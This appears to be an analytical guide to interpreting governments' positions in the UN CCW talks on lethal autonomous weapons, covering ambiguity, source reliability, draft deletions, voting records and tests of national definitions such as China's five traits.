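# Reading Strategic Ambiguity in National Positions on AI Arms Control

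## The talks on AI weapons and what makes a position ambiguous

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A drone whose pilot watches a video feed and picks each target is not autonomous in this sense, however much software it carries. An autonomous drone might fly to a stretch of road, compare its camera images with stored pictures of tanks and dive on whatever matches. Countries already develop and use weapons that choose their own targets, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

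Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether AI weapons need their own rules. A government's national position is everything it has put on record there in papers, speeches, votes, drafting changes and reservations. Many of these positions can be read in more than one way. One state calls for a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons but defines them so narrowly that it would give up nothing. Another endorses human control but lets each army decide what that means. An analyst, for instance in a foreign ministry, has to work out what the position means and what the state will probably do.

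### The convention and its veto

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties. The convention sets few rules itself. Its parties add protocols, each on one kind of weapon, that bind only the states that join them. The hopeful precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before any army had used it. By May 2026, 111 states had joined that protocol, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) noted in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*.

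The parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, starting in 2014. In 2016 they replaced the meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every party and first met in 2017. Its early reports mostly listed rival options, which ranged from a treaty to no new law, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties gave the group the firmer task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in the wording reprinted by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025). The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, merged the states' proposals into one draft and took it through thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, at the end of a session that ran past midnight. The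 report contains an agreed description of LAWS, affirms that the law of armed conflict applies to them, and calls for human judgment and control.

Consensus in CCW practice means that no party objects, so each of the 128 parties has a veto, which applies to procedure as well as treaty texts. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how, in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, and the parties had to hold their annual meeting informally. Two years later the parties again failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure. Because of the veto, a phrase that survives in a CCW text shows only that no party blocked it, and a missing phrase may be due to a single delegation. A government that shares Russia's objections can keep quiet and let Russia object. A state can also call loudly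 for a treaty that it knows another state will block.

The Seventh Review Conference, which the parties hold every five years to take stock, ran from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November. The parties endorsed the September elements and told the expert group to write the instrument by 2028, but did not decide whether it will be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate" on the last night, so the group will "elaborate" an instrument instead. Løvold supports a treaty, but the adopted document does lack the word "negotiate". The group will meet for ten days a year from 1 March 2027, and its 2028 report must recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The group must also agree on that recommendation by consensus, so the states that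 kept the question open in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

Switzerland, which presided, called the decision a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both views have merit, because the group has moved from listing elements to drafting a document, but it is not yet clear what kind of document it is.

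### The camps and their numbers

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol in November 2026. According to the legal news site Jurist, the wider majority behind them argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Those laws, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions. They do not specify which of these judgments a person must still make when a machine picks the target. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria's delegate warned that without legal clarity there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The quotation comes from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript produced by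 speech-recognition software, so the exact wording may be inaccurate. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict and those that target people, and that restricts the rest.

States support a treaty to different degrees. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mix of legal and political commitments. France told the same September meeting that the next mandate could be to negotiate, then added that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus.

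The United States and Russia both hold that existing law suffices, but they want different things from the talks. The American working paper of 4 November 2026 argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It said a non-binding document would be best because states could apply it at once, without waiting for ratification, and revise it as technology changes. It added that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. The United States does want a detailed document on how existing rules apply. Russia's delegate asked in September for a forum for discussion and saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. The delegate called human control important but insisted that its forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide".

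| Proposal or decision, November 2026 | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

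China fits neither camp. In 2018 it declared support for a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which on its face puts it among the treaty-seekers. Its later papers, however, use a cumulative definition of the weapons to ban, which covers only weapons that meet every condition on a list. One condition is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. In September 2026 its delegate welcomed the expert group's report, supported "continuous development of rules" and hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate, but did not mention binding force in the short statement. Other states put the unity of the forum first. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology, and Japan wanted rules that could command consensus among all the major players. Japan's position reflects a serious worry that a protocol would restrain only the states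 that joined if the main producers stayed outside it.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds in speeches. Nearly everyone accepts that the law of armed conflict governs AI weapons. States that want a treaty think that general rules, which each state applies as it sees fit, will lead to many incompatible standards. States that oppose one think that detailed rules fixed in a treaty will fit the technology badly or deprive them of weapons they want.

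The counts of states in each camp measure different things, so comparing them takes some care. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Brazil spoke in September 2025 for 42 states that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. By the end of the September 2026 session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of which were parties to the convention, a little over half of its 128 parties. In November the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument, which is a weaker position than support.

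The largest figure, 163 votes for a UN draft resolution, is the least informative about which states want binding rules. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament and decides by majority vote, approved the draft on 29 October 2026, with 5 votes against and 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The sponsors' text urged the parties to move to negotiating an "instrument", which need not be legally binding, so a state could vote yes and still prefer a voluntary code. The five votes against don't measure opposition to binding rules either. Japan, which was not among the five, told the UN in 2024 that the talks should produce effective rules and not legally binding provisions, and other states may share that view without having said so.

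### Four kinds of ambiguity

Positions in these talks can be unclear in several ways, and the differences affect what an analyst can do about them.

An expression is vague when it has clear cases but no sharp boundary. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reported that some states at the 2025 sessions opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" because they found it unclear. A word with a true double meaning instead has two fairly definite readings. At the same sessions, some delegations took "identification" to range from finding a new target to matching the intended one, while others took it to mean only classifying a target as the intended one.

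Silence is the absence of a rule where a reader would expect one. Human Rights Watch points out that the September 2026 report does not mention the design and development of autonomous weapons, although earlier drafts did. A conditional promise commits a state only if a condition is met. According to another unofficial United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it was ready to join the consensus on that report "on the clear understanding that" its elements had a certain standing.

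A direct question to the delegation can clear up a double meaning, because the delegate need only choose one. Asking about a vague phrase will at best shift its unclear boundary a little. A conditional promise may state its condition plainly but leave unclear who decides whether it has been met. Silence gives the analyst no words to interpret, and a text's failure to mention something does not necessarily mean that it is permitted. States that have joined the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for example, must review the legality of a new weapon while they are still developing it, regardless of what the CCW's experts leave out.

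A position can be narrow without being vague. A ban on weapons that meet five strict conditions may be quite precise. If it misleads, it does so because listeners take "fully autonomous" in its ordinary sense, while the state defines the term more narrowly in the detailed text. An analyst who classifies such a position as vague will ask for clarification that the state has already given.

Strategic ambiguity is wording that one state deliberately leaves open for its own benefit, while constructive ambiguity is wording that negotiators jointly leave open so that states that disagree can accept the same text. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" in the 2023 mandate appears to be constructive. "Nature" covers legal force, so the treaty-seekers could read the mandate as a step towards a protocol and the Americans as a step towards a voluntary document. The speaker in Netherlands and You's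 *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing from the Dutch mission in Geneva, called the mandate "a carefully crafted formula". The parties used constructive ambiguity again in November 2026.

The wording alone rarely shows which kind of ambiguity a phrase is, because the same phrase can be both. Thirty delegations may accept an open formula to reach agreement while one accepts it because it never wants the question settled. Drafting history helps, because a state that resists every later attempt to tighten the phrase, in whatever direction, is more likely to be using it strategically. Russia's insistence that each state choose its own forms of human control may be an example, though an unusual one, since Russia openly argues for leaving the question open. A delegation may also be unclear because its government has not decided on a position, a possibility the two terms leave out. Løvold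 heard that the Russian head of delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind, which could be the truth or a tactic.

### What the analyst has to predict

Asking whether a state will comply involves three separate questions. Suppose a government supports banning autonomous weapons that nobody can switch off, and the ban becomes law.

The government might breach the text by fielding a weapon with no means of stopping it. It might use a gap in the text by fielding a weapon that has an off switch but otherwise hunts targets on its own for days, which complies with the wording but defeats the purpose most other parties thought they were agreeing to. Or the other parties might propose extending the ban to that second weapon, and the government would have to accept or refuse the wider text.

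The answers can point in opposite directions. This ban is so narrow that a state with no use for unstoppable weapons will almost certainly never breach it, but that also leaves the state plenty of room for the second course. A forecast of "95 per cent likely to comply" could then be correct but useless to a minister who wanted to know whether long-range hunting drones would appear on a border. The word "defection" adds to the confusion, because people use it both for breach and for doing through a gap what the rule was meant to prevent. An analyst who calls the second kind defection is taking a side on what the rule was for, and the state will usually deny it. The analyst should say whose reading of the commitment the forecast assumes.

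The three questions can also be answered at different times. States cannot breach a protocol on autonomous weapons until one exists, and under the November 2026 decision that cannot happen before the parties receive the group's report in 2028. Until a protocol exists, states can breach only the general law of armed conflict and their own promises, such as Japan's 2024 statement that it has no intention of developing lethal weapons with no human involvement at all. Conduct in the gaps can be observed now, without a treaty, to the extent that armies allow it. Acceptance of a wider text comes up at every session of the expert group from March 2027, each time one delegation proposes a stronger phrase and another has to agree or object.

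## Collecting the record and establishing who is speaking

A government seldom sets out its view of AI weapons in one document, so an analyst has to assemble it from working papers, speeches, votes, drafting amendments, statements read into the record and remarks to reporters. These sources vary widely in authority. Several ministries may have cleared a working paper, while a remark in a night session may be one delegate's own wording.

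### Which documents carry weight

International law has a rough rule about who can bind a state by speaking, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in its *Guiding Principles* on unilateral declarations (2006). Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can do so by public declaration. Other officials can do so only within their own field and with their government's authority. The declaration must also be clear and specific. Very little of what governments have said about AI weapons would pass that test, so most of the record is evidence of what states want or will tolerate, not of what they are obliged to do.

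A leader's statement ranks highest but is usually short, and may use a phrase such as "human control" without explaining it. Working papers are a better guide to meaning. China's 2018 support for a protocol drew attention, but only the conditions listed in its later papers show how little the ban would cover. Speeches rank below papers because delegates cut them to fit the time available. China's short statement of September 2026 did not mention binding force, but this omission does not show that its position had changed.

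A state's vote is clear, but it applies to a text that someone else wrote. A drafting change shows which words a state considers important enough to contest, provided the analyst can establish who asked for it. In an interpretive statement, a state records how it understands a text it accepts, and that reading is close to the defence it will offer if accused of a breach.

Press remarks come last, partly because reporters and editors reshape them. The Jerusalem Post ran a Reuters story on the November 2026 outcome under the title *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, and the same page carried a headline saying that Israel, Russia and the United States "oppose" those talks. None of the three blocked the talks, but they opposed binding rules, as the story explains.

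When two documents conflict, the more specific one should usually prevail, unless somebody of higher rank has clearly withdrawn it since.

### Comparing versions and languages

Russia's objection to the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, exists in more than one English version. The official United Nations verbatim record notes that the delegate "spoke in Russian" and lists the paragraphs Russia would vote against. A press summary, reprinted in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), paraphrases the complaint that the resolution sought to undermine the CCW. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), on the following year's vote, is labelled "Unofficial translation". The press summary is enough for the gist, but quotations should come from the verbatim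 record, and an argument that depends on a single word requires reading the Russian.

The Geneva meetings are harder to document. Many analysts will start from the UN's unofficial machine transcripts, which contain errors. Some are harmless, such as the many spellings of the Dutch chair's name or "laws" for LAWS, but others change the meaning and could mislead an analyst. In the transcript of the September preparatory meeting, for example, the chair lists "a requirement of controlling human judgment" among the agreed elements. He almost certainly said "control and human judgment", the pair of terms that appears in other accounts of the report.

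Recordings can be incomplete. The United Nations transcript of a meeting on 4 September includes a warning that the audio, once more than three hours long, now lasts nine minutes. Such transcripts show who spoke and roughly what they said. For the exact words, a better source is the delegation's own written statement, which delegations can ask the UN to post.

Drafts need the same care. The chair revised his "rolling text" repeatedly between 2024 and 2026, so it helps to compare the versions side by side and date each change. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, has followed the text closely. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, describes changes the chair presented to observers in January, and Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, covers the March session. Both write for a campaigning organisation,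 so they are more reliable on the sequence of events than on motives.

### The September deletions

The expert group finished its report in a closed session, without UN cameras or civil society observers. Over roughly fifteen hours, American and Russian diplomats removed a clause on ethical considerations and requirements that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that people check targets picked by AI before a strike. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays this account from the Washington Post, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that the final version dropped explainability and traceability, and narrowed its scope from all international law to humanitarian law.

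There is good evidence that both delegations worked to weaken the draft, but little to show which of them wanted which cut. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", which does not rule out others. Austria's delegate complained on the floor a week later that "a few delegations" had brought changes at the last minute, without naming the delegations.

Neither the State Department nor the Russian Foreign Ministry answered the Post's questions, so we can only infer their reasons for the individual cuts from their general position. According to Reuters' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Russia's delegate also told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons had "big advantages" and could reduce harm under humanitarian law.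 A delegation that considers existing law sufficient will see any standard not already in that law as a new duty and strike it out.

Removing "predictable" and "reliable" suggests that at least one of the two did not want a standard by which others could judge its weapons. It does not show that either army would accept erratic weapons, since commanders have their own reasons to want weapons that work. Part of the idea also survived in the agreed measures, which the chair said rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood". Commanders do not need traceability to win a battle, but it helps outsiders establish who was responsible when something goes wrong, so its removal is better evidence of how much scrutiny a state will accept.

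Readers can infer the least from a deletion of the ethics clause, because a state that wants the document to restate the law would delete that clause however seriously its forces take ethics. Narrowing the scope to humanitarian law matters more in practice, because it excludes human rights law, which governs most police use of force.

The requirement for people to check targets looks like the most damaging loss. NV writes that humans would have had to "verify" targets, while IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) uses "review". Verifying a target means confirming that it is what the software takes it to be, but a review could be a glance at a list. Both outlets were paraphrasing the Post, and neither quotes the deleted clause. On a strict reading, the clause would have ruled out most of the weapons under discussion, because a drone that picks its target after launch cannot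 wait for somebody to check. Any government that wants such weapons would have had to resist it. The deletion confirms that the United States and Russia want to keep the option, as they say openly, but it does not show how much checking their forces do. The adopted report still says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

### The November deletions

At the review conference the wording changed several times in two days. Løvold published the sequence.

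| Time, November 2026 | Mandate under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" proposed for "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with binding and non-binding elements |
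| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

By two in the morning, the states seeking a treaty had already given up the promise of a binding text, yet Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate". So Russia was resisting both a treaty and a verb that implies states will bargain over the outcome and then have obligations to each other under it.

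"Elaborate" does not rule out a treaty, however. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored proposal to set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention in 2024. Russia accepted the verb when it wanted a treaty, so the word alone is weak evidence of whether a state wants one.

"Prohibitions and restrictions" is an odd phrase to strike from a mandate under this convention, whose full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". By November, though, the phrase also stood for one side's demand. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the conference that week for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The group can still write prohibitions without the phrase in its mandate, and the September elements already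 restrict systems that cannot comply with the law. But when somebody proposes a ban in 2027, Russia's delegate can reply that the parties considered putting the phrase in the mandate and took it out.

These deletions are better evidence about Russia than about the United States. Løvold attributes the last night's objections to Russia, though his headline blames both countries. The United States had its own proposal for a non-binding document, but once Russia had refused, the Americans did not need to show how far they would have gone to block the text.

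### Türkiye joins the consensus on its own terms

A state that cannot remove a word from a text, or chooses not to try, can put its interpretation of the word on the record. Türkiye did so on 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its report. Its delegate said Türkiye understood "must", wherever it appeared in the text, to reflect existing obligations, which apply to each state only to the extent that it already has them.

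The practical effect is clearest in the paragraph on legal reviews of new weapons. The duty to carry out these reviews comes mainly from the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Türkiye has not joined. On Türkiye's reading, a sentence saying that states "must" carry out reviews does not change its obligations. The delegate also denied that accepting the text amounted to recognising customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whatever treaties they have signed. Türkiye thus rejected both treaty and custom as grounds on which it might be bound to carry out reviews.

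The statement also said that references to human control set no new standard and do not require constant direct control, and that weapons may perform autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised beforehand. It added that the report must not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The machine transcript has "instrument or laws" here, very probably a mishearing of "instrument on LAWS".

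Türkiye joined the consensus, but analysts should not count it as a supporter of mandatory weapons reviews on that basis. Its statement is good evidence that it will reject any later claim that the report created a duty for it. The statement is no evidence that Türkiye will skip reviews, since a state can review its weapons without being obliged to. Nor does it settle what "must" means for other states, because one state's reading does not bind the others. The chair agreed to put the statement on record but did not endorse it by doing so.

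The delegate spoke on the basis of "the paragraphs we agreed on so far" and listed six of them by number. The group kept editing that evening, so an analyst has to check the paragraph numbers against the adopted report.

Türkiye's position is at least clear. Governments that share its view of "must" but did not say so are on record as accepting the same text without conditions.

### Russia's missing instructions

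Under the consensus rule, a delegation that stays silent lets a text pass, but its silence may not mean it agrees. In September, some delegations may have stayed silent because they were exhausted. According to the Post, the American and Russian teams had about ten lawyers each, and the changes came so fast that smaller delegations could not keep up.

Moscow's silence is not a sign that Russia is undecided. The head of its delegation reportedly had no instructions in November, and a diplomat who took this at face value might wrongly conclude that Moscow had not made up its mind and that a little more time or softer wording would persuade it.

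The rest of the record points the other way. In September Russia had already told the preparatory meeting that the group should remain "a forum for discussions". In the week before the conference, its delegates had very exact instructions about how observers could take part. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, describes the conditions Russia set at two smaller CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November. Observers such as the European Union were to speak only in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the whole slot had to stop. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

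The ministry was able to specify when the EU may take the floor, so it could also have told its delegation what to do about the verb in the mandate, an issue it had known about for months. Moscow more likely chose not to authorise agreement, which had the same effect as an instruction to refuse and was easier to explain informally to other delegations. Still, the report is hearsay, and nobody outside the delegation can rule out a slow bureaucracy. The expert group's next meeting, in March 2027, will be a fair test. Moscow will have had three months to send instructions by then, so if the delegation still has none, Moscow is withholding them deliberately.

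The same episode shows the risk of treating the United States and Russia as a bloc. They cut the September text together, but in November the United States objected to Russia's conditions on observers.

### Votes and signatures over several years

Single statements can mislead, so it helps to follow one state through a series of similar decisions. The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, once in its First Committee and again in full session. The figures in the table come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* for 2023, the United Nations for 2024, and, for 2025, both Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and the UN's library catalogue.

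| Vote | Stage | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| December 2024 | Full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| November 2025 | First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| December 2025 | Full Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| October 2026 | First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals barely change, and part of the change is due to attendance. Support rose by eight votes in the under four weeks between the two votes of 2025. Individual states' votes are more informative. Belarus and Russia voted against in 2023, 2024 and 2026. India voted against in 2023 but was not among the opponents in 2024 or 2026. Israel abstained in 2023 and voted against in 2026, while China abstained both times. Some states may have shifted because the text grew more demanding. In 2023 the sponsors mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect views. By 2025 they wanted the CCW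 to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations.

Votes on individual paragraphs show more about a state's position than the final tally does. In 2024 Russia opposed ten paragraphs and abstained on the others put to a separate vote, so its ministry's list shows which passages it could tolerate.

The most important change is in the US position. In 2023 the United States neither opposed nor abstained, so it either voted yes or was absent, and in 2024 it was again not among the opponents. In October 2026 it voted against. Its votes on a related resolution help to date the shift: according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States supported a text on AI in the military domain in 2024 and opposed it in 2025, after the change of administration.

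The American "no" on autonomous weapons is weaker evidence of Washington's views on them because it now opposes so many UN texts. On the same day in October 2026, it cast the only vote against a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms, which the committee had adopted without a vote from 2022 to 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択* (2026). In December 2025 it had joined Israel and Ukraine in opposing a text on transparency in outer space, according to the United Nations. It does not oppose everything. In the United States' *Explanation of vote* from the 2025 session, it was "pleased to join consensus" on a text about computer security, though it warned about costs. The working paper of November 2026 is better evidence of what it thinks about autonomous weapons.

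Even official records need checking. The library entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists Russia and China as additional sponsors. Russia was not among the draft's 21 original sponsors, and it voted against the resolutions before and after this one, so the entry is almost certainly a cataloguing mistake.

Signatures on voluntary declarations are another record of national positions over time. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* follows the three declarations produced by the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the 2023 Hague declaration but not the 2024 Seoul text, which the United States and more than 60 other countries signed. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed, and China, Israel, Russia and the United States did not.

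These texts are not legally binding, so even a state that dislikes treaties could sign one. The United States says it prefers voluntary documents, which makes its refusal harder to explain than its opposition to a protocol. It may have disliked the particular text, or the new administration may dislike such declarations in general.

States' speeches also change over time. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in May 2023 that other delegations put human control first and that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different". By September 2026 Russia was calling human control important, but it still left each state to choose what form that control takes, so it conceded less than the later statement suggests.

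### Promises between leaders in Lima and Shenzhen

The clearest promise on record between the two largest military powers came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House announced that both leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China's published account contained the same commitment. The commitment is one sentence with no means of checking compliance, but neither government can later deny having said it. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, not warning systems or the advice software gives a president.

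A year later the United States voted against a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which passed by 115 votes to 8. That is a reason to check whether the Trump administration has reaffirmed the Lima statement before relying on Biden's affirmation. The vote itself did not withdraw the statement, since a government can keep a promise and still reject a UN text on the same subject.

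Accounts of the November 2026 talks in Shenzhen differ. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Donald Trump spoke of agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

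The Chinese phrase and Bessent's only partly overlap. China's wording covers AI in general and does not mention weapons. Bessent's covers military decisions but only requires people to be "involved", and an officer who approves a day's list of targets in a few minutes might meet that requirement. A reader who combines the two phrases would infer a promise of human control over military AI that neither government has made.

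A promise that appears in only one side's account is evidence mainly about that side. Bessent's remark belongs under the American position because it shows that a senior official was willing to tell the public that the United States had accepted the principle. Its weight is limited even there, because military policy is not a treasury secretary's field and nobody put the words in a document. The entry under the Chinese position should read "reported by the United States, not confirmed". Xi may have agreed orally and preferred not to publish it, he may have said something vaguer that Bessent made firmer in retelling, or the interpreters may have produced slightly different sentences. The published accounts do not show which happened, so an analyst should not accuse China of breaking the promise if its army later fields a weapon that Bessent's sentence would exclude.

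Beijing's failure to contradict Bessent is only weak evidence, since governments often leave a foreign official's flattering summary uncorrected. It would be stronger evidence if China repeated the military wording in a working paper for the expert group, or if Washington wrote it into the directive on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon is revising.

Reports about promises still under discussion carry less weight. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported shortly before the Shenzhen meeting that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Until one of them publishes something, such a report is a reason to ask their diplomats about the talks, but it isn't part of any government's position.

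## Testing which weapons a definition would ban

A page-long definition of autonomous weapons can still cover no weapon that any army owns. An analyst can check by breaking the definition into parts, noting what it would forbid, and applying it to actual weapons.

### Taking a definition apart

The analyst first writes each condition on its own line and checks whether "and" or "or" joins them. Adding a condition with "and" can only narrow the definition's coverage, while adding an alternative with "or" can only widen it. The Group of Governmental Experts moved from "or" to "and" in its own drafts. According to the United Nations (2026) machine transcript for the morning of 31 August, Norway's delegate recalled that identifying a target had once been one of several alternative criteria for an autonomous weapon. Later drafts required a weapon to identify, select and engage its target. Norway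 called accepting this "a big concession".

Adding a condition to an exclusion has the opposite effect. If a definition exempts weapons that meet one condition, requiring them to meet a second as well exempts fewer weapons, so the definition covers more.

The next step is to check which acts are banned. A state that accepts a ban on use may still develop, build, stockpile and sell the weapon. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, included a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from a few for training and countermeasures. The chair dropped the paragraph on 3 September 2026. According to that day's United Nations transcript, some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would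 weaken existing duties. The cut left the description of the weapons unchanged but removed the draft's limits on owning them.

The analyst also checks whether the definition depends on a weapon's purpose or its capability. A definition covering weapons "designed to" kill people depends on the maker's intention, while one covering weapons that "can" do so depends on performance. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the chair defended the capability test with the example of the German 88-millimetre gun, which was built to shoot at aircraft but became famous for destroying tanks. Purpose is also hard to establish from outside, and Norway called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove". A capability test can instead be too broad, covering equipment that few people think of as a weapon. China's example was a device that lights up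 the battlefield and might, in extreme circumstances, hit somebody.

It is best to choose the test weapons before reading the definition and to use the same set for every government. Otherwise, an analyst will be tempted to pick the ones that embarrass a rival. The set should run from old weapons that few people worry about to one that exists only on paper.

### China's five traits

China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons in an April 2018 position paper. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses the same list to describe "unacceptable" weapons, which states should prohibit, as opposed to "acceptable" ones, which states should regulate.

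In the 2022 paper, lethality means a payload sufficient to kill, which nearly every weapon has. Autonomy means the absence of human intervention and control "during the entire process of executing a ...". If the task includes launching the weapon, no weapon qualifies, because somebody always launches it, but many existing missiles qualify if the task starts after launch. Impossibility of termination means nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Indiscriminate killing means the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". Evolution means the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

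Paragraph 11 introduces these traits with the words "should include but not limited to". This could mean that other traits can also make a weapon unacceptable, which would widen the category, or that an unacceptable weapon must have all five traits and perhaps more, which would narrow it. Paragraph 12 then suggests a legal ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Read strictly, that makes all five together sufficient for a ban but leaves open whether four would be enough.

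The cumulative reading is safer for predicting what China would sign, because the paper proposes a legal ban only on weapons with all five traits. China could still point to the paper's open wording if anyone accused it of proposing an empty ban. A Chinese delegate could resolve the ambiguity by saying whether China would prohibit a weapon that had every trait except evolution.

The paper also leaves a gap between its two categories. An "acceptable" weapon is always under human control, can be suspended at any time, and complies with the law of armed conflict. A munition that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars, and that its crew cannot call back, fits neither category. It isn't "unacceptable", because it does not kill regardless of target and never learns, but nobody can suspend it, so it isn't "acceptable" either. China may think of the categories as two ends of a scale, but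 it supports "tiered and categorized regulation" only for the acceptable weapons, and even there it wants each country to decide on its own measures.

The trait of indiscriminate killing raises a different problem, because the law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats the group's draft prohibitions as expressing that existing rule. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the CCW parties distinguish between weapons inherently incompatible with the law, which states must prohibit, and all others. No army could lawfully use a weapon with all five of China's traits today, whatever its view on human control. The contested case is a weapon outside human control that hits only lawful targets, and China's ban would not cover it.

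A new treaty could still add a ban on developing or owning such weapons, but China's 2018 offer covered only use. Its 2022 paper refers to an instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems" without specifying which acts would be banned. The paper's model is the protocol on blinding lasers, which bans use and transfer but not development.

### The American and British definitions

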